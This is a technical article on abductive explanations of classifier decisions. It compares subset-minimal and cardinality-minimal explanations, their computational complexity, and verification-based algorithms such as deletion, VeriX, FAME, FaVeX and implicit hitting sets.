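# Subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal abductive explanations: how hard each is to find and which one a safety argument needs

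## What an abductive explanation is, and two ways for it to be minimal

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals. An abductive explanation of one of its decisions is a set of input features whose values alone determine that decision. If income and repayment history form such a set for a refused application, then every application with the same income and history is refused, whatever the applicant's age, address or savings. Research in formal explainable AI derives these explanations from a logical description of the classifier and can therefore prove them correct. Popular tools such as LIME and Anchors instead sample the classifier's behaviour, which gives no deterministic guarantee, as Fernandes and Rocha (2026) note in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*.

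A list of all the features would always guarantee the decision but explain nothing, so researchers ask for a minimal set. "Minimal" can mean two things. A set is subset-minimal if it guarantees the decision but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. It is cardinality-minimal if no set with fewer features guarantees the decision. Every cardinality-minimal set is also subset-minimal, but the converse is false, and for many kinds of classifier a cardinality-minimal set takes far more computation to find.

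### Sufficient sets

Take a classifier f with n features. Feature i draws its values from a domain, which may be {0, 1}, a list of colours or an interval of real numbers, and the input space F contains every combination of such values. An instance is one input x from F together with the decision f(x). For a set S of features and a second input z, write (x_S; z) for the input that has x's values on S and z's values everywhere else. Then S is a sufficient set for x if

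f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z in F.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives the same definition, up to notation. The set of all features is always sufficient, because it leaves nothing to vary. The empty set is sufficient only if the classifier gives the same answer on every input. Sufficiency is also upward closed, meaning that every superset of a sufficient set is sufficient, because fixing more features leaves fewer inputs on which the decision could change.

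"Every z in F" covers even unrealistic inputs. If the features include age and number of children, the condition applies to a three-year-old with four children. This makes the guarantee strong but tends to make the sets large. Bassan and colleagues discuss this common criticism, which has led to probabilistic versions of the definition.

A small example, also from Bassan and colleagues, will serve throughout. The classifier has three features with values 0 and 1, and

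f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3).

The instance is (1,1,1), and the decision is 1. With three features there are only eight sets to go through.

| Features held at 1 | Sufficient? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | (0,0,0) gives 0 |
| {1} | yes | x1 = 1 already makes f equal to 1 |
| {2} | no | (0,1,0) gives 0 |
| {3} | no | (0,0,1) gives 0 |
| {2,3} | yes | x2 AND x3 equals 1, whatever x1 is |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} | yes | each contains {1} |

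### Subset-minimal and smallest

A sufficient set S is a subset-minimal explanation if no proper subset of S is sufficient. Because of upward closure, it is enough to check the sets formed by removing a single feature from S. If S without feature i is not sufficient, then neither is any subset of S that leaves out i. A sufficient set S is a cardinality-minimal explanation, or smallest explanation for short, if no sufficient set for the same decision has fewer features.

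In the example, both {1} and {2,3} are subset-minimal. The set {2,3} qualifies because neither {2} nor {3} is an explanation on its own. Only {1} is also cardinality-minimal, since it has one feature and {2,3} has two.

Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal. Let S be a smallest explanation. Any proper subset of S has fewer features than S, so if it were sufficient, S would not be smallest. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, not even upward closure, so it still holds if the definition of "sufficient" changes. The converse is false, since {2,3} is subset-minimal but not a smallest explanation.

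The sets {1} and {2,3} have no feature in common, so removing features from {2,3} can never produce {1}. Testing whether a set is subset-minimal only requires looking at its own subsets, whereas a smallest set must be no larger than any other sufficient set, including those that share none of its features. The difference in size can be nearly as large as the number of features. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND … AND xn), with all features at 1, the two subset-minimal explanations have 1 and n − 1 members.

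Neither kind has to be unique. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, describe a classifier of pairs of integers that outputs 1 whenever at least one of the two is positive. For the pair (3, 2), the first number alone is a smallest explanation and so is the second. A less artificial case comes from *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, in which Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) study a toy model of university admissions. An applicant with work experience, a good grade average, a passed entrance exam and no earlier application gets in, and the decision has three subset-minimal explanations:

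- work experience and grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

The first is the smallest, and the other two are no less correct.

A feature is relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one subset-minimal explanation of that decision, and necessary if it occurs in every one. In the running example, all three features are relevant and none is necessary. Someone who sees only the smallest explanation, {1}, does not learn that features 2 and 3 together are also sufficient for the decision.

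*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) shows that changing a necessary feature can leave the decision unchanged if another feature changes with it. Its example is a classifier that outputs 1 when Z holds and X and Y agree. At the instance where all three hold, the only subset-minimal explanation contains all three, so each feature is necessary, and changing any one of them alone flips the decision. Changing X and Y together leaves the decision at 1 because they still agree.

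### Contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation answers the question "why this decision?". The companion question is "why not another one?", and its answer is a set of features that could have changed the outcome. A set S is contrastive for x if

f(z_S; x) ≠ f(x) for some z in F,

where (z_S; x) takes its values on S from z and keeps x everywhere else. In what follows a contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal set of this kind unless the text says otherwise. Usage varies here as well: in *Additive Models Explained* (2025), for instance, "contrastive" also covers sets that are not minimal.

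The running example has two contrastive explanations, {1,2} and {1,3}. Setting x1 and x2 to 0 flips the decision, and so does setting x1 and x3 to 0. Changing x1 alone doesn't flip it because x2 AND x3 still holds, and changing only x2 and x3 doesn't flip it because x1 still holds. Changing all three features can also flip the decision, but {1,2,3} is not subset-minimal because it contains both of the other sets.

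A set S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S do not form a contrastive set, since both conditions mean that varying those features never changes the decision. For example, {1} is sufficient, so {2,3} is not contrastive. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved a tighter link between the minimal sets of each kind in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, and the algorithms for finding smallest explanations rely heavily on that link.

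### Where the idea comes from

The word "abductive" goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in the late nineteenth century described inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Usually more than one hypothesis would explain the same observation. Artificial intelligence researchers who took up this problem also adopted Occam's advice to prefer the simpler explanation, and found that "simpler" could be defined in more than one way.

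*A Measure of Arbitrariness in Abductive Explanations* (Caroprese, Trubitsyna and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a break-in at a computer system. Only an account holder could have done it. Staff have accounts if they have completed training and hold a current clearance, and visitors have accounts if the head of IT approved them. Tom and Mary are staff, Dan is a visitor, and the records show that Tom completed training. To blame Tom, an investigator must assume that he accessed the system and that his clearance was current. Blaming Dan also takes two assumptions (the access and the approval), but blaming Mary takes three, because nobody recorded her training. All three explanations are subset-minimal. A rule that prefers the fewest assumptions keeps the explanations that blame Tom and Dan and drops the one that blames Mary, although she differs from Tom only in having no training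 record.

The standard logical form of an abduction problem consists of a theory, a set of possible hypotheses and an observation. An explanation is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the observation. *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1995) is the standard reference on how hard explanations are to compute.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied the scheme to machine learning in 2018. The theory becomes a logical description of the classifier, the hypotheses become the statements "feature i has the value it has in x", and the observation becomes the decision. In general abduction, there may be no explanation, and the hypotheses may contradict the theory. Neither problem arises for a classifier, because the instance x satisfies all the hypotheses at once, so they are consistent, and together they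 always imply the decision. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that it has since been disputed whether "abduction" is the right word for the result, and defends the connection, but the definitions do not depend on the outcome of this dispute.

Subset-minimal explanations also have roots in Boolean logic. An implicant of a formula is a conjunction of variables or negated variables that makes the formula true, and it is prime if removing any part means it no longer does so. The formula x1 OR (x2 AND x3) has two prime implicants, x1 and (x2 AND x3). The subset-minimal explanations of a positive decision are the prime implicants that agree with the instance. For a negative decision, they are the prime implicants of the negated formula that agree with the instance. At (1,0,1), the prime implicant (x2 AND x3) does not agree with the instance because x2 is 0,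 so {1} is the only subset-minimal explanation.

Shih and colleagues introduced this notion for classifiers, also in 2018. Their method translates a Bayesian network classifier into a decision diagram, a compact flowchart that gives the same answers, and reads the prime implicants off the diagram. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva needed only a classifier that can be written as constraints for a solver, and they demonstrated their method on neural networks. They also defined both kinds of minimality, and remarked that the subset-minimal kind matters more in practice because the cardinality-minimal kind takes so much computation to find.

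### The names in use

The two lines of research produced several vocabularies. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the most common current terms: AXp for a subset-minimal abductive explanation, CXp for a subset-minimal contrastive one, and "weak AXp" for a sufficient set that need not be minimal. It lists "PI-explanation" (short for prime implicant) and "sufficient reason" as other names for an AXp.

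"Sufficient reason" has two meanings in this literature. Darwiche and Hirth use it for what Shih and colleagues had called a PI-explanation, which must be subset-minimal. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses it for any sufficient set, and calls the problem of finding one of bounded size Minimum Sufficient Reason.

| Name | Used this way by | What it requires |
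|---|---|---|
| PI-explanation | Shih and colleagues | subset-minimal |
| sufficient reason | Darwiche and Hirth | subset-minimal |
| sufficient reason | Barceló and colleagues | sufficient only |
| weak AXp | *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* | sufficient only |
| AXp | Ignatiev and colleagues in 2020 | subset-minimal |
| minimum-size abductive explanation | Fernandes and Rocha | smallest |

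Some papers use one name for both kinds of minimality. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) calls a PI-explanation "a minimal/minimum" abductive explanation, though its algorithms look for subset-minimal sets. Shih and colleagues describe PI-explanations in their introduction as the "smallest subset" of features that makes the rest irrelevant, but their formal definition requires only subset-minimality. The formal definition determines which kind a paper means, so it is worth checking before relying on any claim about "minimal" explanations.

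The "minimum-cardinality explanations" in that paper also differ from smallest explanations in the sense used here. For a positive decision, such an explanation is a smallest set of the instance's positive features that preserves the decision when the other positive features are switched off and the negative ones are left alone. This tests only one alternative input, whereas sufficiency requires testing all of them. For example, when a classifier identified one member of Congress as a Republican from 16 votes, the minimum-cardinality explanations contained 3 votes and the smallest PI-explanations contained 9. Shih and colleagues prove that the two kinds of explanation coincide for monotone classifiers, whose score never falls when a feature rises.

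### How to say that an explanation is hard to find

Complexity theory classifies yes/no questions by how the computation needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. Here the input is a description of the classifier, an instance and sometimes a set of features or a number. Four classes are enough for most of what follows, and each contains a natural question about explanations.

P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. "Is S sufficient?" is in P when the classifier is a decision tree. An algorithm can follow every branch that agrees with the values of S, and S is sufficient if all the leaves it reaches have the same class.

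NP contains questions about whether a solution exists, where a proposed solution is quick to check. For a neural network, "is S contrastive?" is such a question. Finding an input that changes the decision may be hard, but we can check a proposed input by running the network on it.

coNP contains the reverse kind, "does every case pass?", where a single counterexample is a quick proof of "no". The sufficiency check for a neural network has this form: S is sufficient if every input that agrees with x on S gets the same decision. A "yes" has no obvious short proof, because there may be exponentially many such inputs.

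Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p") stacks one on the other: "is there a choice for which every case passes?" The question whether a decision has an explanation of at most k features looks exactly like this:

there is a set S with |S| ≤ k such that, for every z in F, f(x_S; z) = f(x).

Even if we guess the right S, confirming it is a coNP question when the classifier is a neural network. For a decision tree, this check takes polynomial time, so the whole question drops to NP.

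Σ₂ᵖ can also be defined as NP with an oracle for NP questions, where an oracle is an imaginary solver that answers one kind of question in a single step. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess S, use the oracle to check whether some input breaks it, and accept if none does. Real explanation tools similarly hand their sufficiency checks to a separate solver and count how often they call it.

A question is hard for a class if one can translate every question in the class into it in polynomial time. A fast method for the hard question would therefore give a fast method for every question in the class. A question is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and belongs to it. For neural networks with the common ReLU activation, Barceló and colleagues proved that the sufficiency check is coNP-complete and that the question about k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A fast method for answering this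 yes/no question about k features would also give a fast way to find the size of a smallest explanation, by trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the first "yes".

A subset-minimal explanation always exists, so the corresponding yes/no question is trivial. The difficulty of finding one is usually measured by the number of oracle calls. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva find a subset-minimal explanation with one sufficiency check per feature, but their method for finding a smallest explanation may need exponentially many checks.

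All these hardness results rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which almost everyone in the field believes but no one has proved. If P = NP, then coNP and Σ₂ᵖ also equal P, and polynomial-time algorithms could find smallest explanations even for neural networks. The claim that finding a smallest explanation of a neural network's decision is harder than answering a single sufficiency check rests on a stronger assumption, NP ≠ coNP, which is also unproven.

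Hardness is also a worst-case measure. To explain why a linear classifier abstains from a decision, Fernandes and Rocha solve an optimisation problem that is NP-hard in general. In their tests on ten public datasets, this was faster than an earlier method that guarantees only subset-minimality.

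## Finding a subset-minimal explanation by deleting features

The usual way to find a subset-minimal explanation is to start with all the features and delete those that don't matter. Ignatiev and colleagues gave this algorithm for classifiers in 2018. For an instance x with n features, it runs as follows.

1. Let S be the set of all n features.
2. Go through the features one at a time, in any order. For each feature i, check whether S without i is still sufficient. If it is, remove i from S. If not, i stays in S for good.
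3. Return S.

The idea is older than explainable AI. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) credits a 1991 method for finding a minimal set of conflicting constraints in a linear program. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the same loop for neural networks.

### Why one pass is enough

S is sufficient at every stage, because the algorithm removes a feature only after checking that the remaining features are sufficient. The algorithm also never has to retest a feature it has kept. This is less obvious, because a feature that was needed early on might seem removable after others have been removed.

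Upward closure ensures that a feature the algorithm keeps cannot become removable later. Suppose feature i is in the final set S. When the algorithm tested i, the current set T contained all of S, and T without i was not sufficient. S without i is a subset of T without i, so by upward closure it is not sufficient either. Therefore no single feature can be removed from S, which is all that subset-minimality requires. The search takes n checks, one for each feature.

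The proof uses nothing about the classifier except upward closure, and it breaks down for guarantees that lack this property, as probabilistic ones do.

If T without i is not sufficient, some input agrees with x on every feature in T except i and gets a different decision. Most solvers return such an input when the check fails, and VeriX collects these inputs without extra computation. The finished explanation then comes with a concrete input for each of its features, showing why that feature cannot be removed.

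### The order of the features decides the answer

Take the running example, x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1). Three of the six possible orders show what can happen.

| Order | First check | Second check | Third check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | {2,3} is sufficient, drop 1 | {3} is not, keep 2 | {2} is not, keep 3 | {2,3} |
| 2, 1, 3 | {1,3} is sufficient, drop 2 | {3} is not, keep 1 | {1} is sufficient, drop 3 | {1} |
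| 2, 3, 1 | {1,3} is sufficient, drop 2 | {1} is sufficient, drop 3 | the empty set is not, keep 1 | {1} |

Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so the other three orders give the same results. The procedure returns {2,3} if it tries to delete feature 1 first, and {1} otherwise.

Whether deletion finds the smallest explanation can depend on the order in which it tries the features. Suppose a classifier with 110 binary features outputs 1 if the first 10 are all 1, or if at least 50 of the other 100 are. At the instance where every feature is 1, the smallest explanation consists of the first 10 features, and every other subset-minimal explanation has 50. Deletion finds the smallest one only if the first 51 features it tries all come from the group of 100, which happens for about one random order in 750. Otherwise it deletes one of the first 10 while at least 50 of the other 100 remain, and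 it ends with an explanation of 50 features.

For every subset-minimal explanation M, some deletion order makes the algorithm return M. If the algorithm tries the features outside M first, it can delete all of them, because the remaining features always include M and are therefore sufficient. It then tries the features of M and can delete none of them, because M is subset-minimal. A smallest explanation is also subset-minimal, so finding one amounts to finding an order that returns it.

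That doesn't make the problem easier, because we can't write down the good order without knowing which features to put last, and those are the features we are trying to find. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a circular dependency.

In practice, researchers guess which deletion order will give a small explanation. VeriX changes one pixel at a time, measures how much the network's confidence changes, and tries deleting the least influential pixels first. On MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic sign images, the difference was much smaller, with 357 pixels for this order and 384 for a random one.

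A better deletion order can make explanations much smaller. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor called VeriX+, which orders pixels by calculating how far the predicted class's score could fall if each pixel varied alone. For one traffic-sign network, this reduced the average explanation from 529 pixels to 334 on the same images, even though deletion returned the explanations as minimal in both cases. None of these orderings comes with a bound on how much larger the result is than the smallest explanation.

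### What one check costs

An MNIST image needs 784 checks, which is not many. Whether the search is fast depends on the cost of each check.

For a decision tree, the whole search runs in polynomial time, at most about n times the size of the tree. For a ReLU network, each check is coNP-complete. Papers on network verification often call it NP-complete, which is true of the reverse question, whether some input changes the decision. So "polynomial with an oracle" describes only the number of checks, and the running time for a network can still be exponential.

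For neural networks, no cleverer algorithm can avoid the hard checks unless P = NP. The empty set is sufficient exactly when the network is constant, and it is then the only subset-minimal explanation. So we could test whether a network is constant by running any algorithm that finds subset-minimal explanations and checking whether it returns the empty set.

This test is hard because solving it would also decide whether a Boolean formula is unsatisfiable, which is a coNP-complete problem. Given any formula, we can add a new variable y and build a ReLU network that computes "formula AND y". On inputs of 0 and 1, NOT a is 1 − a and a AND b is max(0, a + b − 1), so the network is about as large as the formula. It outputs 0 whenever y is 0, so it is constant exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding subset-minimal explanations of ReLU networks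 would therefore decide unsatisfiability in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

Subset-minimal explanations are therefore the easier kind only by comparison. For networks, all the practical work goes into making fewer checks or cheaper ones.

### Checks in a small region around the input

The original definition lets the free features take any value. VeriX instead lets each free feature move by at most ε from its value in x. A set is then sufficient if no such change to the free features alters the decision. Fixing more features still leaves fewer inputs to check, so upward closure holds and the deletion algorithm works unchanged.

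With this restriction, each check amounts to deciding whether a small perturbation can change the network's output, which engineers already had tools to do. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves that any sound and complete tool for this task is sufficient if it lets the user fix chosen features, and that one query per feature is enough. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) concludes from this that explaining a decision in this restricted sense is about as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor for the number of features.

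The worst case is still exponential, but typical cases get easier. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Modern verifiers first calculate bounds on the network's output over the whole region. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier picks a unit whose input could have either sign and treats the two cases separately, repeating this within each case if necessary. The number of cases can double with every split. In a small region, most units have inputs of only one sign, so the verifier has fewer units to split on.

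We give up the guarantee for inputs further away. The explanation also depends heavily on the choice of ε. In one of VeriX's examples, an image of a zero, the explanation at ε = 5% roughly follows the shape of the digit. At 1%, no allowed change to the image affects the decision, so the explanation is empty.

Wu, Wu and Barrett also prove that the explanation is sufficient if the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts an insufficient set, and subset-minimal if the checker is also complete, meaning it accepts every sufficient set. An incomplete checker sometimes returns "unknown", and the algorithm must then keep the feature. The explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. When Wu and colleagues replaced their complete verifier with a faster incomplete one, the average MNIST explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331, while the time fell from 175 seconds to 106.

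A time limit has the same effect, since a check that runs out of time also ends in "unknown". VeriX limits each check to 300 seconds. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) notes that even complete verifiers often work with numerical tolerances. A claim that an explanation is exactly subset-minimal therefore depends on every check finishing and on sufficiently precise arithmetic.

### Fewer checks

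If most features are irrelevant, checking them one by one is wasteful. VeriX+ instead tests whether half of the remaining features can be deleted together. If they can, one test removes the whole batch. If not, it splits the batch and tries again.

Deleting features in batches gives the same explanation as deleting them one by one in the same order. If a whole batch can be deleted, upward closure implies that each of its features could have been deleted in turn. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, batching cut the average time from 399 seconds to 46 without changing the explanations.

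Batching is slower than one-by-one deletion when most features have to stay. With four features that are all needed, binary search makes five checks, one more than one-by-one deletion. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that on a large network whose explanations covered more than half of the image, binary search took 9,165 seconds per image and one-by-one deletion took 7,980. The paper's program, FaVeX, starts with batches and switches to single features the first time a feature tested alone fails its check.

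QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm that Wu, Li and colleagues adapted, also works by halving. If it cannot delete the first half of the features, it tries the second half before splitting either. With m features, it makes about log₂ m checks at best and 2(m − 1) at worst, or between 10 and 1,566 for an MNIST image. Because it may delete later features before earlier ones, it can find a different explanation from plain deletion. On the traffic-sign network, with the older ordering, QuickXplain returned 485 pixels instead of 529 and took 287 seconds instead of 234. Wu and colleagues offer it as a way to get smaller explanations in more time, but the better ordering alone cut plain deletion's result to 333.6 pixels, and QuickXplain reduced that only to 333.4.

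Both methods keep exact subset-minimality, as long as the checks themselves are exact.

### Cheaper checks

The other approach makes each check easier. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) run the checks on a smaller copy of the network. They merge neurons that behave alike on the inputs being checked and track the resulting error, so that the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. If a set is sufficient for the smaller network, it is also sufficient for the original.

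A failed check on the small network does not prove that the feature must stay, because the failure may come from the merging. The method therefore runs the input that caused the failure through the original network. If the decision changes there, the feature must stay. Otherwise, the method repeats the check on a somewhat larger network. The first network has 10% of the neurons, and each larger one adds another 10%, up to the full network if necessary.

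Bassan and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the same explanation as plain deletion if both test the features in the same order. It was also faster on all three of their image collections, including CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

| Images | Plain deletion | With abstraction and refinement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds |
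| GTSRB | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds |

The proof assumes that the verifier gives an exact answer once the method reaches the full network. The verifier used in the experiments computes approximate bounds on the network's outputs, so the explanations found in those experiments are probably minimal only relative to what the verifier could prove.

Even two minutes is slow compared with Anchors, the sampling method, which took about half a second on MNIST. But only 25% of its explanations on MNIST were sufficient, and only 3% on CIFAR-10.

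FAME goes further and gives up exact checks for most of the search. It relies on abstract interpretation, a technique that replaces a program's exact behaviour with a simpler description that is guaranteed to cover it. Here the simpler description is a set of linear bounds. For each rival class i, the bounds limit how far i's score could rise above that of the predicted class. At x itself this limit has some value bᵢ, and letting feature j vary raises it by at most cᵢⱼ. A set A of features can go if, for every rival class i,

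bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over all j in A) ≤ 0.

The sum matters because features that can each be freed alone may not be safe to free together. In the running example, we can free feature 1 or feature 2, but not both. The inequality accounts for such combinations, so FAME can free many features at once without choosing an order first. Finding the largest possible A is a knapsack problem, in which every feature uses up part of a limited budget for each rival class. FAME chooses A greedily, and in single rounds it came within nine features of the best solution on average. It then recalculates the bounds for a narrower set of inputs and tries to free more features.

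Boumazouza and colleagues call the result an abstract minimal explanation. It is sufficient, and no other feature can be deleted using the bounds alone, though a more precise verifier might still remove some. To get exact subset-minimality, FAME uses VeriX+ for a final round of deletion.

An explanation that is not subset-minimal can still be smaller than one that is. On a convolutional MNIST network, VeriX+ alone produced subset-minimal explanations averaging 160 pixels. FAME alone produced non-minimal ones averaging 122, which the last round reduced to 114. This is possible because subset-minimal explanations differ in size, so a search heading toward a small one can stop early and still have fewer features than a search that finished at a large one. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, however, the final explanations were larger than those from VeriX+ alone, with 333 features against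 313.

### The largest networks so far

According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods could compute exactly subset-minimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. For larger networks, these methods found sufficient sets but could not establish that the sets were minimal.

FAME's largest test was on ResNet-2B, a compact CIFAR-10 image classifier with two residual blocks. Exact methods ran out of time or memory, while FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card. It is unclear how small the explanations were, because FAME freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels after the main stage but 241 with the full procedure, even though the later steps can only free more.

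FaVeX has handled the largest network of this group, a seven-layer convolutional classifier with 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban first ran ordinary deletion on it, with a limit of 60 seconds per check. This took about four hours per image on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The MNIST explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, and every one of those pixels was kept because a check had timed out, not because the verifier had found an input that changed the decision. These explanations are adequate evidence that the kept pixels are sufficient for the decision, but no evidence that the network needs any of them.

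FaVeX therefore sorts the features into three groups: those it can prove irrelevant, those for which it finds an input that changes the decision, and those it cannot settle. It treats the unsettled features as free when it tests the remaining ones, which makes it easier to find inputs that change the decision. This took an average of 74 minutes on MNIST and 109 on CIFAR-10, over three images from each. The MNIST explanations had 457 pixels, and FaVeX found an input that changes the decision for 207 of them and left 249 unsettled.

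These 207 pixels do not make the explanation exactly minimal, because the input that changes the decision may also alter unsettled pixels. If the 207 formed a sufficient set on their own, none could be removed and they would be a subset-minimal explanation, but the verifier could not decide whether they are sufficient.

| Method | Largest or slowest test | Time per image | Exactly subset-minimal? |
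|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | about 6 minutes | yes, if every check finishes |
| Abstraction and refinement | convolutional network, GTSRB | about 2.8 hours | yes, if the last checks are exact |
| FAME | ResNet-2B, CIFAR-10 | about 32 minutes | no, only relative to its bounds |
| FaVeX | seven layers, 230,000 ReLU units, CIFAR-10 | about 109 minutes | no, only relative to its verifier |

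The times come from different machines and different values of ε, so they indicate scale but can't be used to rank the methods. Unlike ordinary networks, the FaVeX network was also trained to be easy to verify. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) still lists verifiers' inability to scale to state-of-the-art neural networks as a limitation.

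## Finding a smallest explanation, and why it is harder

Deletion ends at a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, but some other sufficient set may be smaller. To find out, we have to return to the Σ₂ᵖ question of whether fixing some set of at most k features keeps the decision the same whatever values the other features take. This calls for a search through sets of features and, for each set, a search through inputs for one that changes the decision.

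### Choosing a set and checking it

Finding a smallest explanation is hard because there are so many candidates. An MNIST image has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten pixels. For classifiers such as neural networks, checking a single candidate is also hard.

Searching for a smallest explanation and checking a candidate are each hard on their own. Checking is fast for decision trees, which brings the problem of deciding whether an explanation of at most a given size exists down to NP, but Barceló and colleagues proved that it is still NP-complete. For a neural network, checking would be hard even if we were given the right set S, and a successful check would show only that this many features are enough. To know that S is smallest, we would also need, for each smaller set, an input showing that the set is not enough.

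A neural network has both difficulties, one nested inside the other, which puts the question in Σ₂ᵖ. The nesting matters more than the number of searches. Asking whether changing at most k features can flip the decision, as contrastive explanations do, also involves two searches, one for a set of features and one for an input that flips the decision. But a single guess can supply both, and we can confirm it by running the network, so the question stays in NP. A sufficient set must preserve the decision for every input that matches the original on those features, which we can't confirm by guessing one input.

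If an oracle could tell us whether any sufficient set of at most k features exists, we could find the size of a smallest explanation by binary search. The size is between 0 and n, and each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, so ten questions are enough for an MNIST image. *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, 2016) describes the same search for logical abduction in general. Yes-or-no answers about size don't identify the set itself, but n more questions will find one, each asking whether a sufficient set of that size exists without a particular feature.

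Solvers for such two-level questions exist, but they scale much worse than SAT solvers, which decide whether a single Boolean formula can be true. Ignatiev and colleagues built one method on a two-level solver, and it solved none of their 1,642 abduction problems within half an hour each. Their best method, built on SAT solvers, solved 719.

SAT solvers are enough in theory too for any class of Boolean classifiers whose sufficiency check takes polynomial time, which includes decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *ExplAIner* that computing a smallest explanation for these classifiers takes only a polynomial number of calls to an NP oracle. Their theorem also covers many other orderings by which a user might define the best explanation.

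### Explanations as hitting sets

Practical methods for harder classifiers avoid the nested question by working through contrastive explanations. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* that the subset-minimal abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the subset-minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations. The theorem also holds with the two kinds of explanation swapped. It builds on work by Raymond Reiter, who in the 1980s found the same relation between a system's possible faults and the conflicts in its observed behaviour.

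A set S of features is sufficient exactly when the features outside it do not form a contrastive set. Those features form a contrastive set exactly when they include all of some contrastive explanation C, which means that S and C have no feature in common. So S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Such a set is called a hitting set, and a smallest explanation is a hitting set with the fewest features.

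The contrastive explanations in the running example are {1,2} and {1,3}. Feature 1 is in both, so {1} hits both. A hitting set without feature 1 must contain feature 2 to hit {1,2} and feature 3 to hit {1,3}. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {1} and {2,3}, the two subset-minimal explanations found earlier. Conversely, a set that hits both {1} and {2,3} must contain feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3, so the minimal ones are {1,2} and {1,3}, the contrastive explanations.

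If a contrastive explanation has only one feature, every hitting set must include that feature. The necessary features of a decision are therefore exactly those that can flip it on their own, and we can find them with one query per feature, without computing any abductive explanations.

With more than two classes, the theorem holds only if contrastive explanations answer "why not some other class?" rather than "why not class B in particular?". For example, suppose a classifier of two binary features gives class A at (1,1), class C at (1,0), and class B whenever the first feature is 0. At (1,1), the only contrastive explanation for B is {1}, but {1} is not sufficient for A because changing feature 2 gives C.

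### The implicit hitting set algorithm

The full list of contrastive explanations may be exponentially long, so the implicit hitting set algorithm finds them only as needed while searching for a smallest hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues developed the version for classifiers in 2018 by adapting the 2016 method for abduction. The algorithm keeps a list of sets to hit, initially empty.

1. Find a smallest hitting set h for the list.
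2. Check whether h is sufficient. If it is, return h.
3. If it is not, the solver has found an input that agrees with x on h and gets a different decision. Add the set of features on which this input differs from x to the list, and go back to step 1.

On the running example, with the least helpful choice whenever several hitting sets tie, the search goes as follows.

| Sets to hit | Smallest hitting set chosen | Is it sufficient? | Set added |
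|---|---|---|---|
| none | the empty set | no, (0,0,0) gives 0 | {1,2,3} |
| {1,2,3} | {2} | no, (0,1,0) gives 0 | {1,3} |
| {1,2,3}, {1,3} | {3} | no, (0,0,1) gives 0 | {1,2} |
| {1,2,3}, {1,3}, {1,2} | {1} | yes | none |

In the last row, {1} is the only hitting set with one feature. If the algorithm had picked {1} in the second round, where all three features tie, it would have finished after two checks instead of four.

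Every set on the list is contrastive, because changing its features flipped the decision. Every sufficient set must therefore hit every set on the list, so it has at least as many features as h. If h is sufficient, it must be a smallest explanation. The search always ends, because the set added in step 3 shares no feature with h, so h is never tried again, and there are only finitely many sets to try.

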